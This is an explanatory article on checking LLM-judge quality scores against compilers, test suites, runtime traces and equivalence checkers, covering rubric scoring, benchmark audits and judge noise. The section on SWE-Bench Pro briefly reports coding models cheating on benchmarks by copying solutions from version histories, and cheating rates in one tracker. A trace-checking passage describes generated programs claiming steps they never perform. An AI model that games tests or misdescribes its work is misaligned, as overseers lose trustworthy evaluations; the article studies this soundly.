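# Checking LLM-Judged Quality Scores Against Compilers, Tests and Runtime Traces

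## LLM judges, deterministic oracles and the rankings they produce

An LLM judge is a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT) instructed to score or compare pieces of work. The work is usually produced by another model, and may be a function, a bug fix, or the output of an agent, which is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. Developers and researchers like LLM judges because they cost little and will rate almost anything. One way to test whether their ratings can be trusted is to put the same outputs through a mechanical check, such as a compiler or a set of tests, and see whether it ranks them in the same order as the judge.

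*From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 42 studies of LLM judges in software engineering. Some of the judges rate one output at a time, and others pick the better of two or rank a longer list. Some prompts include a correct solution for comparison, but many do not.

Many judges work from a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with weights. For a function that adds up the prices in a spreadsheet and counts empty cells as zero, a rubric might give 3 points for adding up the right column, 3 for treating empty cells as zero, and 1 for readable variable names. If a submission adds up the right column and has readable names but does nothing about empty cells, the judge marks the first and last criteria as met and the middle one as unmet, for a score of (3 + 1)/7, or about 0.57. The judge bases this score only on reading the code, without anyone having run it.

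A deterministic oracle is a mechanical check that should return the same verdict on the same output every time. The term "oracle" comes from software testing, where it means the source of the correct answer that a program's answer has to match. A compiler is a simple oracle that checks whether code follows the rules of the language closely enough to become a runnable program. A test suite goes further by running the code on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Other checks use a runtime trace, a record of the calls, values and events in a program's or agent's run. If an agent says in its final message that it ran the tests, a short script can search the trace for the call that ran them.

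Whether the spreadsheet function passes depends on which of these checks one uses. It compiles, and it passes a test on a sheet with no gaps, but it crashes on a sheet with an empty cell and so fails a test that uses one. Each result is correct for what it covers but is no evidence about anything else, so the function would pass a test suite whose author never thought of empty cells.

That narrowness is one reason to use a judge as well. Ordinary tests don't measure whether code is readable or whether it helps the person who asked for it, and both are among the criteria that He and colleagues collected from the literature. Some work is also hard to write tests for, such as web scraping and training AI models, which they mention. A judge needs only text, while running tests requires someone to set up the right language version, the right libraries and perhaps a database for each project.

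A pass/fail verdict also ignores partial completion. In *CodeJudge*, Tong and Zhang (2024) give the example of a function that should put the letters of each word in alphabetical order. One attempt sorts the letters but forgets to join them back into words. Another is an empty function. Both fail the tests, yet a programmer would much rather start from the first, and their judge gives the first 0.5 and the second 0. The 0.5 is reasonable, but one of the judge's explanations for it is wrong about what happens when the code runs. It says the code returns lists of letters instead of strings, when Python actually stops with a type error before the function returns anything.

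A major advantage of deterministic oracles is that a program's appearance doesn't affect their verdicts. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, put the comment "correct code" at the top of programs that gave wrong answers, and judges built on models from 2024 and early 2025 accepted more of these programs than they had without the comment. Such a comment doesn't change an oracle's result, because compilers discard comments and tests check only the program's behavior. Oracles can still be wrong, since tests can miss a defect or require something the task never mentioned.

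Judge noise is variation in a judge's scores between repeated runs, as when the same patch gets 0.6 today and 0.7 tomorrow. Judge bias is a stable error that raises or lowers the scores of one kind of output on every run, so averaging over more runs does not remove it. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) measures bias separately from noise.

### Three levels of comparison

The question of whether the judge and the oracle agree has at least three answers, depending on what one ranks. An invented example has two tasks and three systems, where each system is a model together with the software that runs it.

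| System | Easy task, tests | Easy task, judge | Hard task, tests | Hard task, judge | Mean judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | 0.90 | pass | 0.40 | 0.650 |
| B | pass | 0.85 | fail | 0.42 | 0.635 |
| C | fail | 0.88 | fail | 0.30 | 0.590 |

Pooling all six outputs, three of which pass and three of which fail, gives nine pairs of one passing and one failing output. The judge scores the passing output higher in six of the nine pairs, so it appears to have some skill.

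Among pairs of outputs for the same task, the judge ranks one of two correctly on the easy task and one of two on the hard task, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing. The pooled figure was higher because the judge gave lower scores to everything on the hard task, where more outputs failed. That difference between tasks raised the pooled figure without showing that the judge could tell a good solution from a bad one on the same task.

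Finally, rank the systems. A passed two tasks, B one and C none, and the mean judge scores fall in exactly that order, so system-level agreement is perfect. (Three systems can only stand in six orders, so pure luck would produce this result one time in six.)

Within-task agreement matters when choosing among five attempts at the same bug, and system-level agreement matters when choosing which coding agent to buy. Pooled agreement matters when applying one rule, such as "accept anything above 0.8", to every task.

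Real data show similar gaps. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five LLM judges each ruled on 4,000 head-to-head contests among nine systems, with human votes as the standard rather than an oracle. The median judge agreed only weakly with the humans on individual contests, with a kappa of 0.217, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Its ranking of the nine systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.667, which means that 30 of the 36 pairs of systems were in the same order as in the human ranking. Kappa and tau are different scales, so the difference between the two values isn't meaningful, but the results show that a judge can be unreliable on single verdicts and still get most of the ranking right. Averaging over many contests doesn't guarantee an accurate ranking, since one of the five judges had a tau of only 0.167, or 21 of the 36 pairs.

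*Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) includes a more extreme case from document search, a deliberately crude baseline that keeps an initial batch of 256 human judgments and labels every other document irrelevant. Its labels agreed with human labels less well than chance (an alpha of −0.34). Yet on two of the measures, the ranking of search systems they produced correlated at 0.70 with the ranking from full human labels. Agreement on system rankings is therefore fairly weak evidence that a judge labels individual outputs accurately.

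### From CodeJudge to rubrics written by agents

In 2024, Tong and Zhang measured how well an LLM judge's verdicts correlated with test results. They had GPT-3.5 analyse each program step by step against the task description, then used a second prompt to turn the analysis into a yes or a no. On HumanEval-X, a set of 164 introductory problems in several programming languages, they reported rank correlations of 0.612 when the judge also saw a correct solution and 0.502 when it did not. The two usual measures of rank correlation, Kendall's and Spearman's coefficients, are identical here because the judge and the tests both return only two values. On competition problems, without a correct solution, the correlation fell to 0.153. The model dates from 2023, so these figures are out of date, but the method of checking is still used.

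Those problems called for short, self-contained programs. A patch, meaning a proposed change to a code repository, is harder to judge because the changed lines may depend on thousands of lines that the judge isn't shown. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI had an agent explore the repository and write a rubric specific to the task. A judge then scored patches against that rubric without running anything. They used the scores to choose one of 16 attempts at each task. For one of the two models that wrote the patches, choosing by rubric solved 54.2% of tasks, compared with 39.6% for choosing at random and a ceiling of 65.6% for choosing with the tests themselves.

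*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) adapts this selection tool for measurement and compares its scores with test outcomes on several thousand patches.

### How the 2026 study scores a patch

In the first stage, an agent running claude-sonnet-4-6 writes the rubric. It receives the text of the issue (the bug report or request) and a copy of the repository from before the fix, without the version history, so that it cannot look up the answer there. It writes yes-or-no criteria and gives each a weight of 3 (must-have), 2 (important) or 1 (nice-to-have). The four groups of criteria cover the files the patch touches, whether it does what the issue asks, whether it causes collateral damage, and how the changed code should behave when it runs. The agent aims for about 8 + L/12 criteria, up to 60, where L is the number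 of changed lines in the official fix. It receives no other information about the fix. The 500 rubrics have between 8 and 24 criteria, with a median of 10.

Gerek and colleagues also changed the rules so that any correct solution should be able to satisfy the criteria. The agent should therefore avoid requiring a particular function name or location unless the issue specifies one.

In the second stage the judge, gpt-5.4 with its reasoning setting at none, reads the issue, the patch and the criteria in a single call. It has no tools and no access to the repository. It doesn't see the weights either, in case they colour its verdicts. For each criterion i it returns a verdict sᵢ of 1 (met) or 0 (unmet), and with wᵢ as the weight of that criterion, the score of patch p is

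S(p) = Σ wᵢ sᵢ(p) / Σ wᵢ

which is the weighted share of criteria that the patch satisfies. A score of 0.8 is an estimate that the patch meets 80% of the weighted requirements in the rubric. It is not an 80% chance of passing the tests.

One of the shorter real cases comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue asks for a new default for the permissions on uploaded files, the code 0o644, which lets the owner write to a file and everyone else read it. The official fix changes one line. Its verdicts, with the criteria in plainer words, were these:

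| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the default to 0o644 in the settings file | 3 | 1 |
| Touches no unrelated files | 2 | 1 |
| Updates the default in the documentation | 2 | 0 |
| Applies the new default on both upload routes | 3 | 1 |
| Revises the documentation's account of the old inconsistency | 1 | 0 |
| Still applies a permission that the user sets explicitly | 3 | 1 |
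| Updates the existing test of the default | 2 | 0 |
| Leaves files from both routes with permission 0o644 | 3 | 1 |
| Still lets the user switch the feature off | 2 | 1 |

The weights add up to 21 and the satisfied ones to 16, so the official fix scores 16/21, or 0.76. It loses points only for documentation and tests. The agent's instructions cap the weight of such items at 1, but it gave two of them a 2. Had it followed the instructions, the same verdicts would have produced a score of 16/19, or 0.84. The fourth and eighth criteria are also nearly the same. These are minor flaws, but they show how much a score can depend on the rubric, which is set before the judge reads the patch.

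The oracle is the test suite of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects, with 231 tasks from Django. Each task comes from a real issue and has designated tests. Some failed before the fix and must now pass, and others passed before and must still pass. A patch counts as resolved if it passes all of them. Gerek and colleagues took fifteen systems' public submissions from the benchmark's leaderboard, dated June 2024 to December 2025, and their published test verdicts. The weakest system resolved 25.2% of the tasks it attempted and the strongest 79.2%. Of the 7,500 possible patches, 201 are missing, which leaves 7,299 labelled patches, of which 3,688 are resolved. Eight were too long for the judge to read, so 7,291 have scores.

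The pooled comparison uses every patch that has both a score and a label. The within-task comparison can use only 400 of the 500 tasks, because every submitted patch passed on 35 tasks and every one failed on another 65, which leaves no difference in outcome to rank. Comparing patches within a task is also the best justified use of the scores, since raw scores are comparable only between patches that the judge marked against the same rubric. The system ranking averages the scores of each system's failing patches only, because an average over all patches would mostly reflect the share that passed.

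The judge and the oracle are not quite independent here, because the authors improved the rubric-writing agent's instructions with an automated search that tried out wordings and kept those whose scores best matched known test verdicts. The search used 85 of the 500 tasks, so they report within-task agreement separately for the other 415.

All five authors work for Faros AI, which sells this kind of evaluation and would benefit if its scores agreed with tests. *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first*, a post by co-author Thierry Donneau-Golencer, the company's head of product, presents the rubric score as the basis of Time Machine, a product that replays a customer's past engineering tasks to compare AI models. The post also invites readers to ask for a demonstration. Faros Research (2026) publishes comparisons made with the same product. One of them compares two coding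 setups on 197 tasks and finds a difference of 0.45 points out of 100, too small to tell which is better. However, the authors have published the rubrics, the judge's verdict on every criterion and a script that recomputes the results, so readers can check the arithmetic and read each criterion.

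## Choosing a deterministic oracle and checking that it works

The oracle should check the same property that the judge is rating. If a rubric asks whether code runs, gives the right answers and is readable, a test suite can check the first two criteria, so it makes sense to compare its results with the judge's verdicts on those two alone. Some properties have no good oracle. Regehr (2026), in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, includes software architecture, needless complexity and user interface polish among them.

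For properties that do have one, these are the usual choices, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Oracle | What a pass establishes | What it can miss | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | The text follows the grammar of the language | Undefined names, wrong types, wrong answers | Yes or no |
| Compiler | The code can become a runnable program, and in many languages its types match | Crashes and wrong answers at run time | Yes or no, often with warnings |
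| Static analysis | The tool found none of the defects it looks for | Every other kind of defect | Usually a list of warnings |
| Tests | The code gives the right results on the chosen inputs | Other inputs, and requirements that no test covers | Yes or no, or the share of tests passed |
| Trace check | Certain events happened, or did not, during one run | Whether those events did any good | Yes or no for each event, or a weighted score |
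| Formal equivalence | The code behaves like a reference program on every input | Mistakes in the reference program | Yes, no or undecided; some tools give a partial score |

The order is only approximate, since a trace check and a test answer different questions and neither can replace the other.

### Parsers, compilers and static analysis

The CodeJudge program that fails to join its sorted letters back into words has valid syntax, so a parser accepts it. Python reports the type error only when it reaches the faulty line. A static type checker, which works out what kind of value each expression produces without running the program, can catch the mistake in advance if the programmer has labelled the function's input as text. It would not catch the error if the program joined the letters correctly but sorted them in reverse order.

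Code can also compile without working. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Asjad (2026) measured both compilation and correct behavior on the same programs. Asjad took 25 textbook C functions, each with a self-test, and compiled them at five optimization settings. The decompiler Ghidra then turned the machine code back into C. Ghidra's output is hard to read, with made-up names such as param_1, so Asjad had Claude Sonnet 5 rewrite it with descriptive names, better types and comments. This produced 125 pairs of raw and refined versions.

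Of the raw versions, 100 compiled again and 77 passed their self-tests. Of the refined versions, 98 compiled and 75 passed. In each group, 23 programs compiled but failed their self-tests, nearly a quarter of those that compiled. If the compiler were the only oracle, a judge that rightly gave those programs low scores would appear to be wrong.

Static analysis gives a result closer to a graded score, because one can count the warnings. Raw counts can be misleading, since a long program tends to have more warnings than a short one of the same quality. For a patch, it is better to count only the warnings that the change adds.

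### Tests and where their answers come from

Even a large test suite can miss many bugs. Regehr describes a C compiler, written by Claude, that passed the "torture" suite of GCC, a widely used compiler, but still had 34 bugs that made it translate correct programs into faulty ones. He argues that Claude would have eliminated these bugs if it had also used Csmith and YARPGen, tools that generate random test programs. Each can replace a vast collection of handwritten tests.

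Tests also need a source for their expected results. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies and classifies oracles by the evidence used to defend a verdict, such as a written specification, a separate program or the existing code. Its running example is a function that identifies leap years. If the function overlooks the rule about centuries and returns "true" for 1900, tests written by recording its current output will store "true" as the right answer. Those tests will catch later changes to the function, but they will also reject a version that corrects the error.

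The share of tests passed can be a very misleading graded oracle on a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified, because many of the tests already passed before the fix. If a task has 2 tests of new behavior and 98 tests of old behavior, an empty patch passes 98% of them. Requiring every test to pass avoids this, but it treats a nearly finished patch like an empty one. One compromise is to report the two groups of tests separately.

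Regehr describes a similar problem with a type of compiler component that derives facts about the values in a program. The facts must all be true, and they should be as informative as possible. A component that derives no facts meets the first requirement. Regehr therefore gave a coding agent one tool that checked for false facts and another that measured how informative the true ones were, and the agent produced better components than Regehr had seen in a real compiler. Two oracles with opposing requirements are much harder to satisfy with a useless answer than one oracle alone.

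### Checking what happened during a run

Traces are most useful when an output describes how it works. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *More Programs or More Rolls?*, looked at twelve programs that a language model had written to help another model answer questions about databases. Each program chooses the other model's prompts, its tools and the order of the steps. Six of the twelve were described as retrieving information or checking their own answers, but each of those six made a single model call and contained no such step. A judge that reads only the description could easily give credit for those steps, while a script that goes through the trace would find only the one call.

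A step can also exist in the code without running. One program had a step for repairing database queries that crashed. On all ten tasks that Xu and colleagues audited, the first query ran without an error, so the repair step never started, even though a query can run without an error and still answer the wrong question. Another program made repairs over several turns but then returned prose where the task required a query, and it failed tasks that a single plain call had answered correctly. A trace check should therefore establish that the step ran on the given input and returned something usable.

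Trace checks can also give partial credit. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the language models inside telephone agents, scores part of each phone call with ordinary code. For every action the agent should take, the code checks the record for the right tool call, with the right arguments, count and order. An action scores 1 if everything matches, 0.5 if the tool call is in the right place but has a wrong argument or count, and 0 if the tool call is missing, forbidden or out of order. Each action has a weight from 1 to 3, and the agent's score is the weighted average. For example, an agent that scores 1 on an action of weight 3, 0.5 on one of weight 2 and 0 on one of weight 1 gets (3 + 1 + 0)/6, or 0.67.

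Checking a tool call's arguments catches errors that a check of the tool's name alone would miss. Mishra and colleagues describe a courier's agent that calls the correct tool for rescheduling a delivery but passes it a garbled tracking number. Six of the seven models they tested earned between 82.3% and 88.7% of the available points for choosing the right tool, but only between 64.9% and 78.1% for the values they passed. Code can't determine whether the caller had agreed to the new date, because that depends on the meaning of the conversation, so they leave such questions to an LLM judge.

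### Proving equivalence, and working without tests

Formal equivalence is the strongest of these oracles because it covers inputs that nobody thought to test, but it is also the hardest to establish. Rice's theorem implies that no method can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same, so practical tools handle only certain kinds of program or give partial answers. Asjad chose one of these tools, codealign, because it might detect changes in parts of the code that the self-tests never reached. It tries to match the instructions of two functions and gives a graded score. Even a complete proof shows only that the code matches the reference, including the reference's bugs. If a task allows several right answers, such as search results in any order, a correct program can fail the comparison.

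Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, propose a measure for tasks that have no reference program or tests. They have a model write several programs for the same task, run the programs on the same inputs and see how often the outputs differ. Incoherence is the probability that two programs drawn at random give different outputs on a random input.

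When two programs disagree, at least one must be wrong, as long as the task allows only one right output for each input. Let E be the probability that one random program is wrong on a random input. The chance that at least one of two programs is wrong is at most E + E, so

incoherence ≤ 2E

and the error rate is at least half the incoherence. Suppose ten programs try to recognize leap years, and for the year 1900 three return "true" and seven return "false". Two random draws, where the same program may come up twice, disagree with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. The error rate on that input must therefore be at least 0.21. It is actually 0.3, since 1900 was not a leap year. If all ten programs had returned "true", the incoherence would be zero and every program would be wrong.

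Such shared mistakes are the main weakness of the method. Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models from 2025 and earlier on two sets of short Python problems, with ten programs per task and 1,000 generated inputs. On average, incoherence appeared in 69% of the tasks with errors in one set and 66% in the other, so the method missed about a third of them. Still, ranking the models by the share of tasks with some incoherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them against correct solutions, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94, where 1 would mean identical orders.

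The result depends on how varied the programs are. For GPT-4o on the first set, the detection rate rose from 54% to 81% when the researchers increased the randomness of the model's output. Anyone ranking models this way should use the same randomness setting for all of them. Even then, a model can do well by making the same mistake every time.

Incoherence can also expose a judge's errors, even when the correct output is unknown. If the judge rates two programs as fully correct but they give different outputs on a valid input, at least one of the ratings is wrong.

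### Tests that are wrong every time

A faulty deterministic test gives the same faulty verdict every time it runs. OpenAI's 2026 audits of two of the best-known coding benchmarks made it clearer how common such faults are.

The February audit covered SWE-bench Verified, whose tests are the oracle in the study by Gerek and colleagues. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the auditors chose 138 of the 500 tasks because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The auditors found material problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

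In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required details of one particular solution. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, but that name isn't in the task description. A correct patch that uses another name fails before any test of its behavior can run. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered work that wasn't in the description. One such task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

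The 59.4% figure covers only the audited tasks, which the auditors picked because a strong model kept failing them. It corresponds to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks have a material problem. The true share depends on the 362 tasks that the audit did not cover. Selecting tasks this way favors finding tests that reject correct work, because those tests make a model fail repeatedly. When tests accept incorrect work, the model appears to succeed and the task stays out of the audit.

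Some models passed the faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included a recollection that a later version of Django had this parameter. A patch that passes because of such a recollection may be no better than one that fails, so a judge that scores them equally is not necessarily wrong.

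OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement. In July it published an audit of that benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and classed 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In another review, with five software engineers per task, the count was 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had let through, so the real share could be higher.

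This audit did look for tests that were too easy to pass. The engineers named poor coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% were broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests could explain some of those passes, and so could lucky guesses or remembered solutions. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. Cheating rates vary widely by model. On the 25 scenarios in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Faisal reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*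 (2026).

### A test harness that penalized one side

Asjad's tests were sound, but the script that ran them was faulty. To test a decompiled function, the script had to put it back into a complete program, compile the program and run the self-test. In the first results, the refined code was about 20 percentage points behind the raw code, which made it look as though Claude had broken many working functions by tidying them up.

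Three bugs in the script were responsible. In 25 pairs, the script could not connect a function to the rest of the program because the model had renamed the function. In 13 pairs, it garbled the comment at the top of the function so that the comment never ended and the code below became part of it. In 4 pairs, it left in formatting marks that the model had placed around its answer. The prompt had asked for new names and comments, so the script was penalizing the model for following instructions. None of these bugs affected the raw code.

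After Asjad repaired the script, the deficit shrank to two passes out of 125, as reported earlier. Repeating the original measurement or running a significance test would not have exposed the bugs, because the deficit was large and would have appeared every time. Asjad found them by asking whether a 20-point deficit was believable. If someone had used the broken script to check an LLM judge, a judge that preferred the refined code would have seemed to favor attractive code that didn't work.

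The equivalence checker, codealign, failed in a different way. Before collecting data, Asjad decided to rely on it only if it gave an informative result on at least 20% of pairs. It scored both versions in 109 of the 125 pairs, but the result was informative in only ten of those (9.2%).

The problem came mostly from loops. At higher optimization settings, a compiler often adds a check in front of a loop. When codealign could not match that check to anything in the original, it also failed to match every instruction that depended on it. In a five-line greatest-common-divisor function, codealign matched all six instructions at the lowest setting and none at a high one, although both versions were correct. When Asjad switched off the part of the analysis that caused this, the informative share rose to 19.3%, one pair short of the requirement.

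Three of the study's six hypotheses depended on codealign, and Asjad reported all three as untestable. Without a threshold fixed in advance, the low scores could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the programs behaved differently. The codealign paper had already documented the relevant limitations, and Asjad points out that trying the tool on one highly optimized program beforehand would have exposed the problem in an afternoon.

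### Checks to run before the comparison

Checking an oracle should start with outputs whose quality is already known. The official fix for each task should pass. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group runs its own evaluations on only 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones it could validate on its own computers. The official fix is a rather easy case, though, because it will pass even when the tests are too narrow. The known-good outputs should therefore also include correct solutions with different names, extra comments and a different structure. Asjad could have caught two of the three script bugs by renaming a function in a working program and putting a comment above it.

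Known-bad outputs should fail. The unchanged code is one, and others are easy to make by adding a small fault to a correct solution, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". Mughal and Bilal found that researchers more often evaluate an oracle by how closely it resembles an existing one than by whether it catches faults of this kind. Mishra and colleagues ran a similar check using nine pairs of call records, each pair differing in one behavior. When they changed an argument to a wrong value, for instance, the action's label dropped from "met" to "partial", as it should have.

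The next step is to run the oracle several times on the same outputs, because test results can depend on the clock, the network, the test order or the language version. OpenAI mentions tests in the original SWE-bench that could fail because of the operating system or the Python version. Small instabilities add up when every test has to pass. If each of 50 tests fails at random 1% of the time, a perfect patch will fail the suite about 40% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.395). Repairing or removing an unstable test is usually better than averaging over its results.

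The next step is to count the informative pairs, meaning pairs of outputs for the same task that get different results from the oracle. Only these pairs can show whether the judge ranks the better output first. In Asjad's study, after the repairs, the self-tests gave different results in only 4 of 125 pairs. The tests were working, but four pairs are far too few to check a judge's preference between raw and refined code. The count needs no extra runs once the oracle has finished, so it makes sense to do it before running the judge.

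The pass rates themselves are worth checking, as well as the differences between groups. Asjad later found a bug that affected the raw and refined code equally, so comparing the two could not have revealed it. A pass rate near zero on easy tasks, or near 100% on hard ones, is a reason to read some of the outputs. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified on which every submitted patch failed are a sensible place to look for faulty tests, although some may just be hard.

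Finally, the judge should not see the oracle's results. In *MTVA-Bench*, the judge that decides whether the agent followed the rules receives the facts that the action checker recorded, but not the checker's labels or weights. The judge therefore can't copy the labels, but the facts still contain most of what the checker found, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that the judge could reach the same result without them. For a fair comparison, the judge should get only what it would have if the oracle did not exist. Agents' transcripts need particular attention because an agent that runs the tests leaves a line such as "12 passed" in the record, and a judge can get the right answer by reading it.

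## Measuring the judge's noise before trusting a difference

Suppose an LLM judge gives system A a mean score of 0.71 and system B a mean of 0.67. If rerunning the evaluation could easily put B ahead, then whether the oracle also ranks A above B is only weak evidence about the judge's accuracy. Noise also pulls the correlation between judge and oracle towards zero, so a low correlation is hard to interpret without knowing how noisy the scores are.

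### Four sources of noise

Judge sampling is the variation that arises because language models choose their words partly at random. An equally sensible wording of the prompt or rubric would also have produced somewhat different scores. The outputs vary too, because a coding agent rarely writes the same patch twice. The tasks are only a sample of the work the systems might do, and another hundred bugs might suit a different system.

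| Source | How to expose it |
|---|---|
| Judge sampling | Judge the same outputs again with the same prompt and rubric |
| Wording | Rewrite the prompt or rubric, then judge the same outputs |
| Outputs | Run each system again on the same tasks and judge the new outputs |
| Tasks | See how much the difference between systems varies from task to task, or add new tasks |

Judge noise comes from judge sampling and wording. Variation in outputs and tasks would remain even with a perfect judge, and it also affects test results. A system that resolves 60 of 100 bugs could easily resolve 55 or 65 of another hundred.

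Judging the same outputs again doesn't measure how much results vary between attempts or between tasks. If an agent fixes a certain bug in half of its attempts, and the evaluation happens to include a successful one, a hundred judgments of that patch would give it a very precise score but no information about the attempts that fail or about bugs outside the evaluation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variation in outputs "prediction noise" and the variation in tasks "data noise". Their variances add up to the total variance.

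The variation in outputs can be large. In *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), each system made three attempts at each of 284 tasks, which involved answering questions about a codebase, writing tests or reorganizing code. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex tool, passed 43.5% of its attempts but passed all three attempts on only 29.2% of the tasks. It must therefore have had mixed results on at least 21% of the tasks, which a single run would not have shown.

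### Reliability

Reliability is the share of the variance in a set of scores that is not noise:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of noise)

According to *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), a reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variance in scores reflects true differences in quality and 30% is measurement error. But if we estimate reliability only by rerunning the judge, the "true score" is just the judge's average over endless repeats, so a judge with a stable bias can have a reliability of 1 and still score every item wrongly.

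Reliability also depends on which outputs the judge scores. If the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.06 and the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.28, the reliability is 0.0784/(0.0784 + 0.0036), or about 0.96. If the same judge scores only patches from strong systems, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.06, the reliability is 0.5. A reliability figure measured on a mixed set of systems is therefore too high for comparing the top two.

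Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found this pattern in 350,000 judgments of answers to chat questions. Even across a wide range of systems, differences between systems accounted for only 4.1–4.5% of the variance in scores on two benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. When Anand kept only ten of the strongest current models, the share was between 1.9% and 4.2% on three of the four sets of questions.

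### Repeating the judgments in the patch study

Gerek and colleagues measured the noise from judge sampling on 100 of their 500 tasks. For each task, they took the official fix and the submitted patches with the lowest, median and highest scores. The judge scored these 400 patches five times against the same rubrics, which took 2,000 calls. They then had the agent write three new rubrics for each task and scored the patches against each one.

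| | Same rubric, no reasoning | Same rubric, medium reasoning | New rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a patch's score | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.081 |
| Kendall's tau within tasks | 0.960 | 0.923 | 0.732 to 0.750 |
| Tasks with all four patches in the same order | 63 of 100 | 57 of 100 | 33 to 37 of 100 |

With a fixed rubric, the correlation between two runs of the judge, which estimates reliability, was 0.985, so judge sampling made up only about 1.5% of the variance. The noise was uneven across patches. The scores of 275 patches were identical in all five runs, while the other 125 had an average standard deviation of about 0.064. The average standard deviation was 0.034 for patches with original scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.012 for those with scores of 0.8 or more.

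Rewriting the rubric changed the scores four times as much, or about sixteen times as much in variance. The scores changed because the agent chose different criteria, not because the rubrics differed in length. All three sets averaged between 10.4 and 10.5 criteria and gave nearly the same weight to each group of criteria. Part of the change doesn't matter for a ranking, because a stricter rubric can lower every patch's score together. But the order of the patches also changed, and judge sampling can explain little of that, because the researchers averaged five judgments under each rubric before comparing the orders.

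The choice of patches probably inflates all of these agreement figures relative to ordinary use, because the lowest, median and highest patches are easier to keep in order than a dozen similar ones. When Gerek and colleagues used all 1,451 labeled submissions for the 100 tasks, with one judgment under each rubric, Kendall's tau between rubrics was only 0.669 to 0.677.

Averaged over many tasks, the chance that a passing patch outscored a failing one for the same task changed little across the three sets of rubrics (0.842, 0.842 and 0.818). Results for individual tasks varied much more, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.74 between sets. One rubric per task is therefore enough to estimate how well the method works in general, but choosing between two patches for one bug calls for more caution.

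If that person can afford more than one score per patch, averaging fifteen judgments under one rubric leaves a standard deviation of about 0.082 from rubric and judge together, because averaging doesn't reduce the rubric's share. One judgment under each of three rubrics leaves about 0.048. A rubric costs a median of $0.25, compared with half a cent for a judgment, but the extra 50 cents for two more rubrics is well spent on a single important bug.

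Giving the judge more room to reason made its scores less repeatable, possibly because the reasoning also varies from run to run and the verdict depends on it. It also used about ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text that providers charge for). The change of setting moved the average score by more than 0.10 for 107 of the 400 patches. The study did not test which setting was more accurate, so this isn't evidence that reasoning makes a judge less accurate. Because repeatability changed with the setting, a noise estimate from one setting shouldn't be used for another.

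### Other repeat studies

In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 judge 30 answers about codebases five times each. The five verdicts were unanimous on 99.2% of the answers' 510 rubric items, and the average kappa between runs was 0.983. But an answer passes only if it satisfies every item, so a single unstable verdict can change the result. The verdicts differed on four items, which could affect up to four of the 30 answers.

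Agreement between different judges was lower. On 1,306 rubric verdicts, kappa between Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranged from 0.739 to 0.837. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, reports a similar gap. When one judge scored the same answer ten times, the standard deviation of its scores was between 0.043 and 0.054, depending on what it was scoring, compared with 0.100 to 0.221 across three judges. A judge's consistency with itself is therefore a poor guide to how much scores would change with a different judge.

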